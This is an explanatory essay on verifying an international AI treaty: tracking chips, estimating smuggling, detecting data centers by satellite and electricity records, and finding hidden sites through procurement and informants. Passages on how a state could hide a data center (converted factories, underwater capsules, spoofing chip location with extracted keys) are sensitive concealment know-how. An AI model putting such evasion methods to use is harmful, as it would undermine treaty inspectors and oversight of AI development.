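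Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any fab that inspectors cannot track. This would be effective, but China would have to either admit foreign inspectors to an industry it regards as strategic or close part of that industry. US companies depend on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, so a treaty between the United States and China would also need the cooperation of governments that might not have signed it.

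### What smuggling to China reveals

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Attempts to get around these controls provide the best evidence of how many chips can go missing.

One case closely resembles a chip balance. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. That leaves 50,000 unexplained, which Epoch estimates are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. The gap doesn't show where the chips went, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

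In the largest criminal case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. In passages that Epoch quotes from the indictment, prosecutors say that the company couldn't have stored or used so many servers and that it sent most of them to China through brokers. They say $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. No court had tested these allegations when Epoch published its estimate.

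Trade statistics also suggest that some chips are missing. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so the gap is worth investigating but doesn't prove smuggling. Fortune (2025) reported that Washington had already asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received.

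Publicly alleged diversions add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that the true total was 660,000, about a third of China's computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two estimates. One starts with the alleged diversions and assumes that only about a quarter of cases have become public, a rate based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by how much each one probably sells.

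CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on Chinese websites. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that the sellers' figures were unreliable. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and concluded that the diversions it could identify almost certainly understated the total.

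Investigators can therefore show that many chips are missing, but not how many. Epoch's range is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, enough for thirteen clusters of 100,000. Investigators would have better information under a treaty, because today no one has to register each chip and China does not ban the resale of controlled ones. But a government hiding chips would also have more resources than a smuggler.

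Smuggled chips would also complicate the first inventory. Their owners would have reason to leave them out, since declaring them could expose their suppliers to prosecution. An amnesty for chips declared when the treaty begins would reduce this problem, although the US government might be reluctant to forgive violations of its export controls.

### Checking a chip's location remotely

Visiting every data center often enough to notice that chips have moved would be expensive. Location verification would instead use the chip itself to help prove where it is.

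A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip, and sends back the result. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Servers in several places can narrow down the chip's location. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer.

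The result is only a rough location. This helps a state that doesn't want to reveal exactly where its data centers are, but it would not help inspectors tell a declared building from a secret one in the same city. It also doesn't show what the chip is computing. If a chip stops replying, inspectors don't know whether it has broken, lost its connection or been moved to a hidden site, so somebody has to check in person.

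The most serious weakness is that a state might extract a chip's private key. It could then move the chip elsewhere and leave a cheap computer at the declared site to respond in the chip's place. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by the most capable governments, which would have physical access to them. In late 2024, they estimated that developing more secure chips would take at least two years.

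As a quicker option, they suggest enclosing an existing chip and a small security processor in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They expect development to take one or two years, and manufacturing and installation another year. Each side would also have to make sure that the other had not built in a secret way to extract the keys. Inspectors can install the case only on chips they have already found, so it would not solve the problem of the first inventory.

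As introduced in Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require exporters to build location verification into controlled chips. In January 2026 the Trump administration adopted rules that require chipmakers to verify customers' identities and certify the physical security of the sites where the chips will go, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The rules were part of a policy that allowed some sales to China. They would help fill in a register, but they rely on what companies report and would not reveal whether a chip was later moved.

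### Does tracking chips amount to surveillance?

The blog Astral Codex Ten responded to critics of Plan A, a proposal under which the United States and China would each know where all the AI chips are. Some critics had called this a "global panopticon."

The blog's reply is that governments already regulate many products this way. Companies that make or sell addictive medicines have to register and accept inspections, yet few people consider this a surveillance state. AI chips should be easier to regulate, because fewer factories make them and the buyers are mostly large companies. An H100 costs about $40,000, so laptops and phones don't contain them. The author guesses that the rules would make the AI chip industry more tightly regulated than 95% of American industries, but would barely affect anyone outside it.

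This is persuasive for a register of specialized chips in large data centers. But the comparison with medicines is less reassuring than the author suggests, because US states also record which patients receive them. An AI treaty would need similarly detailed records if its compute threshold fell far enough to include consumer chips, and the objection would then be much stronger. Besides tracking chips, Plan A would eventually let either government stop them remotely, and misusing that power could do more harm than misusing a list of locations.

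### Why track chips before searching for buildings?

Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors monitor both chips and data centers, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable. One reason is that a state could split a cluster of 100,000 chips into twenty clusters of 5,000 at different sites, each drawing about six megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Long-distance connections would make training less efficient, but a determined government could afford this even if it raised the cost by 30%. The secret buildings would be much harder to find, but 100,000 chips would still be missing from the accounts.

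Tracking chips would also be less intrusive than inspecting every data center above a certain size. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, more than 80% of the electricity used by data centers went to work other than AI, so inspectors would spend most of their time in places with no AI chips, including some that handle government secrets.

The case for counting chips is strongest for chips made after a register exists. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track all new chips, they need to search only for those that a state already had when it joined the treaty. But inspectors cannot use chip accounting to locate older chips that the state never declared. They would have to rely on informants, intelligence agencies, and any outward signs that a building houses the chips.

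## How small a data center can be found from outside?

The outward signs of a data center come from its electricity use. A site needs equipment to bring in power and, because AI chips turn nearly all the power they use into heat, equipment to remove that heat. The more chips a site has, the more of both it needs. Analysts can look for this equipment in satellite images and for the load in electricity records. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works comes from undisguised sites, so it is a poor guide to finding one that a state is trying to hide.

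### Signs of a data center

Epoch AI uses three features to distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup diesel generators stand in rows along its sides. A substation, which converts grid power to a voltage the site can use, is usually nearby. Each feature is common elsewhere, since hospitals have generators and factories have substations, so analysts look for all three together. Designs also differ between countries. An American substation is usually an open gray lot, while a Chinese one is often inside a building with only its cables showing.

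Satellite images can also reveal construction. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* relays an Al Jazeera investigation of a site at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia. Images from July 2025 show farmland and a small village. About 15 months later, a vast campus stood there, with a first phase of about 200 MW in service. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that warning signs should be early as well as reliable. Construction is the earliest sign visible by satellite, because it begins long before anyone switches on the chips.

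### What satellites and electricity records measure

Optical satellites photograph the ground in reflected sunlight. The Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* estimates that analysts need images with pixels no wider than 50 centimeters to identify a data center's equipment. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes pixels of 30 centimeters or less. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at the lowest price, photographing all of China once would cost more than $140 million. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with ten-meter pixels, which can show cleared land and new buildings. Analysts could therefore start with the free images and buy detailed ones only for places that look promising.

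Thermal satellites measure the infrared radiation from warm surfaces, even at night. Scher and Thiergart expect a running data center to stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling never stop. Until recently, thermal images were too coarse for this to be of much use. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents need roughly 2,000 square meters of floor space. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) gives the thermal resolution of the American satellite Landsat-8 as 100 meters, so a building of that size would fill a fifth of one pixel. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 meters, and the same building would fill about 160 pixels. FAS expects useful details to be visible at that resolution but has not tested this.

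A thermal image shows how warm a surface is, which is different from how much heat a building gives off. Cooling towers remove much of their heat by evaporating water, which warms the surrounding surfaces very little. Thermal images are therefore better for checking whether a site is running than for estimating how many chips it has.

Clouds block optical and thermal images. Radar satellites can work through clouds and in the dark because they send out microwave pulses and record the echoes. Radar can reveal construction and the movement of equipment, but it does not measure heat. No satellite image shows what is inside a finished building, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that images could distinguish AI data centers from other data centers.

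Electricity records also provide evidence, because a data center's load is high and changes little between day and night, while an office uses much less power at night. The load does vary somewhat, and Epoch AI finds that large AI sites draw on average 60–80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges, aluminum smelters and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity above 10,000 MW.

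Inspectors could see these records only if the utilities cooperated, and many new data centers don't depend on a utility. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, lists 59 data center projects that generate power on site. The Ulanqab campus relies on its own wind farms and batteries. But gas turbines are large enough to count in overhead images, and in the United States their owners need air-quality permits that often list the model and capacity. A site missing from the utility's records may therefore appear in both the images and the permits.

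### Estimating a site's size from its fans

Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI measured how cooling capacity varies with the number and diameter of the fans in hundreds of commercial products. It then uses the formula

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

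where IT power is the power that the computers and their network use, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site implied almost exactly the same figure.

Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. This accuracy depends on identifying the type of cooling correctly. When its analysts mistook air-cooled equipment for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model's estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

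The method also works in China, where public documents are scarcer. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* examines a data center in Inner Mongolia that Huawei had announced. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch estimated the capacity of the cooling equipment at 286 MW, including a building that was not yet running. As a check, it estimated the substation at 304 MW and the backup generators at 230 MW. The highest of the three estimates is about a third above the lowest. Epoch AI judged one building to be operating partly because moving fans had left colored smears in an image of it.

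Estimating the number of chips also requires assuming which chips are inside. Epoch estimates that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center Epoch knows of, needs only about 0.84 kilowatts for each. At those rates, 10 MW of IT power would run about 4,800 H100-equivalents on Horinger's Huawei chips or 11,800 on the newer chips in Memphis. Satellites can only detect sites above a certain physical size, so as chips become more efficient, a site too small to detect can hold more computing capacity.

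### What happened when people looked

All of this assumes that analysts know which building to examine, and finding it is harder. Epoch's database is the largest public attempt to locate AI data centers, but most of its leads come from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. For example, a news report that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, narrowed the search from more than 3,000 American counties to one. Epoch's analysts then looked through images of the county and found a large area of cleared land, with buildings that matched an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

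Epoch has also found data centers by accident, noticing Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio. This is closer to what treaty inspectors would have to do, although the search covered only one business park.

Epoch AI's data center database covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing capacity when it launched in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Koopmanschap and Barten use this figure, which is now out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports an estimated coverage of 44% across 86 sites in September 2026. By November 6 the estimate was 45%, and at the end of that month the database held 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power.

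Epoch's coverage tripled within a year even though companies were installing chips very quickly. Much of what it missed in 2025 was therefore findable, but its analysts had not got to it. Some of the remaining 55% is probably findable too, because Epoch gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But the 90% confidence interval for the share of the world's capacity it has located, estimated at 45%, runs from 30% to 78%, which is too wide for an inspector to use the total to show that nothing was missing.

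The sites in the database average about 160 MW. Epoch warns that the database may have missed many data centers below 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount of computing. Coverage is also thin in China, where a treaty would most need it. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch's data, shows that three of the 86 sites in the September edition were in China. The same methods would probably work less well there than in Texas or Ohio, where permits are often online and local newspapers report on construction.

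FAS tested whether satellite images could be used to check companies' claims about two known sites. One was a 100 MW data center that the developer Khazna was building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the previous day showed disturbed soil inside a new perimeter. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures."

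The other site was xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, where FAS identified three substations. The local utility had given the capacity of one as 150 MW, and FAS inferred the same capacity for another of about the same size. The utility's announcements broadly confirmed this. Epoch estimated 200 to 500 MW from the cooling equipment, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

Overhead images also exposed a violation in Memphis. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 aerial photographs had shown 35. After residents complained, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

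The two cases are good evidence that outside observers can check whether a declaration is correct, but weak evidence that they can check whether it is complete, because FAS knew both locations from the start. FAS considers optical images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, since even a very large hall may look like any other industrial building.

In 2025, AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built an image classifier, a program to identify whether a building in a satellite image is a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

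This is the main evidence for a detection limit of 10 MW, and it is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many sites were in the sample or how often the classifier mistook an ordinary building for a data center (the false-positive rate). If the sample included 20 large sites (an invented number), a classifier that missed one in ten would still have a 12% chance of recognizing them all. The figures also imply that the sample had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW. The 10 MW limit is a round number near the top of that range, and detection could begin to fail anywhere within it.

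### Why smaller sites blend in

Koopmanschap and Barten used Clymer's result, together with data on cooling equipment and buildings, to estimate how detection changes with size.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling visible from above | What looks similar | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Long rows of cooling towers or chillers | Other large data centers | Yes |
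| 10,000 | 10 MW | A group of cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Few buildings of the same size | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Much less often |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | A large share of shops and offices | No |

Going from 100,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents shrinks the site from a large industrial complex to one modest building. The building still needs far more cooling than its size would suggest. As a rough rule, an office needs about 100 watts of cooling per square meter, so the 10 MW needed to cool this 2,000-square-meter data center would cool an office of 100,000 square meters.

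A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 MW of load, normally uses air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or beside the building. Larger sites may have cooling towers, but builders install these only when the load exceeds about 5 to 10 MW, because they would not pay for themselves at smaller loads. By the same rough rule, a 10,000-square-meter office would need just as much cooling, and the chillers on its roof would not attract attention.

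A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container. Its outdoor units are the same as those of any other air conditioner of that capacity, and 43% of American commercial buildings have packaged units of this kind. Drones and aircraft can take far sharper pictures than satellites, but those pictures would not distinguish the site's units from ordinary ones. Drones and aircraft also need permission to fly over the site.

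Smaller data centers are also harder to detect from their electricity use. In 2023 the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers worldwide drew more than 0.1 MW, and that only 335 to 1,325 of them exceeded 10 MW. The 10 MW figure is probably an undercount because they lacked data on many Chinese and company-owned sites. A 0.1 MW load also resembles that of a mid-sized business with refrigerators or round-the-clock equipment, and the United States alone has millions of such businesses.

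The cooling method can miss at least one kind of large site. Epoch notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, which probably draw well over 10 MW. Epoch's analysts recognize these buildings because they have seen others of the same design. An unfamiliar design without visible cooling would be harder to spot. Epoch expects such buildings to become rarer as chips are packed more densely and give off more heat.

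Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single open-source analysis, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but does not establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may well be able to find smaller sites. This uncertainty hardly matters for a treaty with a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, but it would matter a great deal at a threshold of 1,000, and falling hardware needs may push future thresholds in that direction.

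### How many false alarms would a search produce?

A method can be very accurate on each building and still overwhelm inspectors, because there are so many buildings. Suppose that one undeclared data center stands among a million ordinary buildings. A classifier has a 90% chance of recognizing it and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. All these numbers are invented. Inspectors would get about 1,000 false alarms. If $d$ is the chance of recognizing the real site, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $N$ the number of ordinary buildings, the probability that a given alarm is the real site is about

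$$\frac{d}{d + fN} = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 1000} \approx 0.09\%$$

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be hard to achieve. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a group of cooling towers on a small building as anomalous, and cite US data showing that only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. But in a million such buildings, that is 30,000 with towers. To reach 0.1%, a classifier would also have to judge whether the towers were too large for the building, and wrongly flag only about one in thirty of them.

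A second signal can shorten the list. Suppose electricity records also have a 90% chance of revealing the site, and 1% of ordinary buildings have a similar load. If the two methods' errors are independent, inspectors could combine the methods in two ways.

| Inspectors follow up a building if | False alarms | Chance of including the real site |
|---|---|---|
| The images look suspicious | 1,000 | 90% |
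| Both the images and the electricity records look suspicious | 10 | 81% |
| Either looks suspicious | About 11,000 | 99% |

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining images and electricity data because the combination narrows the list and because one method may catch a site that the other misses. The table shows that inspectors have to trade these benefits against each other. Requiring both signals leaves ten false alarms, few enough to investigate individually, but nearly doubles the chance of missing the site. Accepting either signal makes a miss unlikely but leaves more buildings than any inspectorate could visit.

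The two signals are also less independent than Koopmanschap and Barten assume. A hospital, for example, has large chillers and runs all night, so it can trigger both. If 30% of the buildings flagged from images also had a steady load, inspectors would be left with 300 false alarms instead of ten.

Extra signals would be most useful if their innocent explanations differed from those for the signals already observed. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, borrows from the methods banks use to detect money laundering. It suggests watching server imports, company ownership chains, grid connection requests, and job advertisements as well as satellite images. A hospital may have chillers and a steady electricity demand, but it has no reason to import thousands of AI servers through a newly formed company.

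A treaty could also prevent many false alarms by requiring states to declare every data center above 10 MW, whether or not it contains AI chips. Pilz and Heim's estimate suggests that this would have covered only about a thousand sites worldwide in 2023, though the number would be higher now. Analysts could then dismiss alarms at declared sites, and any large data center that remained would be one that a state had failed to report. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 MW would add tens of thousands of small sites to the declarations, most of which analysts could not have told apart from ordinary buildings anyway.

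## What gives away a site that a state is trying to hide?

Detection methods can find a data center of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to disguise it. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might be able to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the upper end to be difficult. They warn that concealment is understudied, so this range is very uncertain.

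The outward signs of a finished building are the easiest to disguise. A state could put its chips in an old factory that already had a large electricity supply and rows of cooling equipment, and satellite analysts would see only a factory. But the state would still need people to build or convert the site, deliver the equipment, replace broken parts and run the computers. This work takes months or years and involves many people, some of them employed by outside companies. Inspectors would therefore have to focus less on how buildings look and more on who built them, what went into them and who works there.

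A treaty could also make hiding a violation in itself. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Article X would require each state to monitor the others with its own satellites and intelligence services. It would forbid interfering with this monitoring or deliberately hiding anything from it, in language borrowed from the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. A rule like this would let inspectors question a roof built over cooling units, even though a company might have built it to reduce noise.

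### Hiding a data center under the sea

Underwater data centers already exist, but they are small. Their servers sit in sealed capsules on the seabed, where seawater cools them, and a cable from shore supplies power and data. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020. It lay 36 meters down and drew 240 kilowatts. A Chinese company, Highlander, operates a commercial one off Hainan.

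In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, James Teague, Ashmita Rajmohan and Yannick Muehlhaeuser ask whether a state could secretly train a frontier model in underwater data centers, using 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimate that the site would draw 150 to 200 MW and consist of 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Cooling would not be a serious obstacle, and neither would power, since submarine cables already carry gigawatts.

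Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by reseating a connector or cleaning a fiber, which they cannot do inside a sealed capsule. A state could install many spare chips and connections instead, but this would be expensive and slow.

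This obstacle is smaller for a state that only wants to run a finished model. Servers that answer separate requests do not all have to stop when one fails, and Microsoft dealt with failures at Orkney by moving work to the servers still running. An underwater site might therefore be more practical for breaking a rule on deployment than one on training.

Thermal satellites would probably miss the site. Its heat would warm the water flowing past by about

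$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{c\,v\,w\,h}$$

where $P$ is the heat output, $c$ is the heat needed to warm a cubic meter of seawater by one degree (about four million joules), $v$ is the speed of the current, $w$ is the width of the site and $h$ is the depth of water that the heat mixes into. Teague and colleagues deliberately choose values that favor detection: 200 MW of heat from a site only 100 meters wide, mixing into only 10 meters of water. Even then, a current of 0.17 meters per second keeps the warming to 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster. In a calm inlet or lake the water could warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, so a state would avoid such places. HotSat-2's sharper images would not help, because the satellite does not record the infrared wavelengths that analysts need to measure sea temperature accurately.

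Underwater microphones have a better chance of detecting the site. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. In shallow water, sound weakens by roughly $15\log_{10} r$ decibels over a distance of $r$ meters. Teague and colleagues estimate that the hum would be 127 to 147 decibels at its source and that a microphone could detect it at about 75 decibels, which gives a range of 3 to 60 kilometers. They consider 5 to 20 kilometers more realistic, because the seabed absorbs more sound over long distances.

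A state's territorial waters extend 22 kilometers from its coast, so the microphone would probably have to be inside them. The type that navies drop from aircraft works for up to eight hours. Even a clear recording would prove little, since ships, wind farms and pumping stations make a similar hum. A small underwater vehicle could settle the question by scanning the seabed with sonar, but the state might detect the vehicle. Teague and colleagues therefore suggest that treaty members agree in advance to host microphones and seabed surveys. A state that refused would attract suspicion.

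Optical and radar satellites cannot see a data center 35 meters underwater, but they can watch the ships and shipyards needed to build it. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle a power cable as large as the site would need. These ships normally broadcast their position, and radar satellites can find one whose transmitter is off. Teague and colleagues assume that only 20 to 30 shipyards could make the capsules. Watching a few dozen ships and yards is a much smaller task than searching every coastline. This monitoring would not reveal a cable laid before the treaty began, or one that appeared to serve a wind farm. But if the site needed frequent repairs, ships would have to keep returning to it.

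Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to hide a data center underground or inside an ordinary industrial building than underwater. At a land site, deliveries and staff would attract little attention, and technicians could reach the equipment. The site might be easier to detect once it was running, but its construction would be much easier to hide. This comparison is a judgment, because they calculated the chances of detection for underwater sites but not for land sites.

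Methods for finding sites on land are less specific. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies can already detect underground construction, but may not be able to tell a data center from anything else built there. Tracing the power supply may also fail, because a state with reactors like those on US Navy ships, which can produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, could power a large site without using the grid. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminum smelter, since a smelter has enough power for a large data center. A converted smelter would also stop shipping aluminum, which customers and trade analysts might notice.

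### Orders, shipments and money

Data centers need many specialized components besides AI chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers' statements and private records could help reveal hidden data centers. The most useful records would cover equipment that few other kinds of facilities buy. High-speed network switches are a good example because large orders go mainly to data centers, whereas factories and hospitals also buy large transformers and chillers. One design that Teague and colleagues cite uses 292 switches to connect 8,192 chips, so an order for hundreds of switches from a company with no known data center would warrant questions. Transformer orders are less distinctive, but they could give an earlier warning because large transformers can take years to arrive.

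A state could buy equipment through shell companies, which have no real business and hide who is paying. Banks face the same problem with money laundering. They must find out who owns a corporate customer, look for payments that do not fit its business, and report suspicious ones to the authorities. Criminals respond by splitting large sums into amounts too small to trigger a report.

The proposal to adapt these methods to AI would link the public records it draws on into one network. Suppose eight new companies each order 40 switches. Each order looks unremarkable on its own, but if the companies share a director and have the switches delivered to the same warehouse, an analyst can treat the orders as a single purchase of 320. The proposal is only a sketch, and it gives no estimate of how many innocent companies such a system would flag.

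Scher and Thiergart expect covert AI projects to leave a money trail because they cost so much. Buying 10,000 H100s would cost about $400 million, which is a lot for a shell company to spend unnoticed. But that is less than 1% of the annual military budget of either the United States or China, and a government could pay for it out of secret spending that no bank would question.

A state could also avoid shell companies by ordering extra equipment for a declared data center and diverting some of it. Inspectors could catch this by comparing the site's purchases with what is installed there, much as they would for chips. If the state made its own transformers, switches and chips, all the orders and payments could stay inside the country, and foreign agencies would see them only by stealing the records.

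Purchases continue after a site opens because equipment breaks. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring chip repair businesses as well as smugglers, and they rate black market monitoring as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or fewer. A state with its own repair workshop would leave fewer such traces.

### The people who would know

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether states are secretly continuing forbidden AI research. Of those meant to find covert projects, it ranks whistleblowers first. Human sources are so important partly because an AI project has a smaller physical footprint than past weapons programs, since only its chips and data centers are conspicuous.

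The number of people to watch is manageable, at least for now. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. If several dozen of these people left their jobs in the same year and moved to a remote city, an intelligence agency might well notice.

Researchers might also give away a hidden site by no longer publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British scientists no longer published papers on nuclear fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so. A similar silence would be harder to interpret in AI, because companies already keep much of their best research secret for commercial reasons.

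Article IX of the MIRI draft would let inspectors monitor where leading AI researchers work. There is a precedent for keeping track of weapons experts in the international center founded in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed, which gave former weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. Because the MIRI draft would ban much AI research, it would be suspicious if a group of leading researchers had no visible employer. A treaty that only required proofs before deployment would leave them free to work in private, so their disappearance would be weaker evidence of a hidden site.

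The draft also provides for interviews with researchers. American and Chinese officials would conduct them, and the researcher's own government could attend to prevent misconduct. Its presence would protect the researcher from foreign pressure, but someone who knows about a secret project is unlikely to reveal it in front of the government running it. UN inspectors had this problem in Iraq in 2002 and 2003, when many weapons scientists refused to speak without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder in the room. Scher suggests also using lie detectors, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

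Inspectors might learn more from people outside the inner circle. Scher and colleagues mention cooling technicians and hardware vendors, who might not know what a site was for but could say where they had installed equipment. Inspectors could compare those answers with the state's declaration.

Human sources may become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research. Scher expects this within several years. A project that would need 500 researchers today might then need 20, leaving fewer people who could defect or carelessly reveal the work.

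### What an insider would need

In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant at Dimona, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper. Before the newspaper published them, Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Anyone thinking of exposing a government's secret AI project would have reason to fear something similar.

Article X of the MIRI draft treaty tries to reduce informants' fear of retaliation. It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report hidden chips, undeclared data centers or false declarations in good faith. States may not dismiss, threaten, prosecute or imprison them, and confidentiality agreements cannot prevent them from reporting. The treaty organization must offer secure channels for reporting and let informants remain anonymous. Other states must offer them and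 their families asylum, supply travel documents and arrange a safe route out. Mistreating an informant would violate the treaty.

The government hiding the project would also be responsible for enforcing the ban on retaliation, so the insider's safety would depend mostly on leaving the country with their family before the government found out. The United States has passed laws to admit such people before. A 1949 law allowed it to admit up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists.

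Another part of Article X could put informants in danger by requiring the treaty organization to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret site to the organization would also be reporting it to the Chinese government. The draft separately protects informants' names, but if only 30 people knew about a site, the details of a report could reveal who wrote it. An insider might be safer going straight to a rival government. A workable treaty would have to let the organization withhold reports about a government's violations from that government.

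Money could also encourage people to come forward. Scher uses the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model. It gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Treaty members would need another source of funds, because a government that breaks a treaty rarely pays a fine. Scher and colleagues do not specify payments in their draft, and they warn that states might see payments as bribes to betray one's country. Asylum and a modest income for life would be easier to defend than a large prize.

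Large rewards could also attract false reports. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his story to help justify its 2003 invasion, but the laboratories did not exist. An informant's report on a data center should be easier to check if it includes the site's location, photographs of the equipment or the chips' serial numbers.

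### Do large secret projects leak?

Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence community would probably notice any large effort involving many researchers and AI chips, but the historical evidence only partly supports this.

| Project | People involved | How well the secret held |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, US atomic bomb, 1942–45 | More than 100,000 at its peak | The public did not know until August 1945, but Soviet spies reported on it during the war |
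| Bletchley Park, British codebreaking, 1939–45 | About 10,000 at its peak | Germany never discovered it during the war, and most of the public learned of it only in 1974. The Soviet Union had a spy there |
| Dimona, Israeli nuclear plant, begun in the late 1950s | Thousands | US spy planes photographed its construction, but American visitors in the 1960s failed to find its underground plutonium plant |
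| Soviet biological weapons program, expanded from 1973 | Tens of thousands | Western governments had suspicions, but learned its extent only after a senior scientist defected in 1989 |

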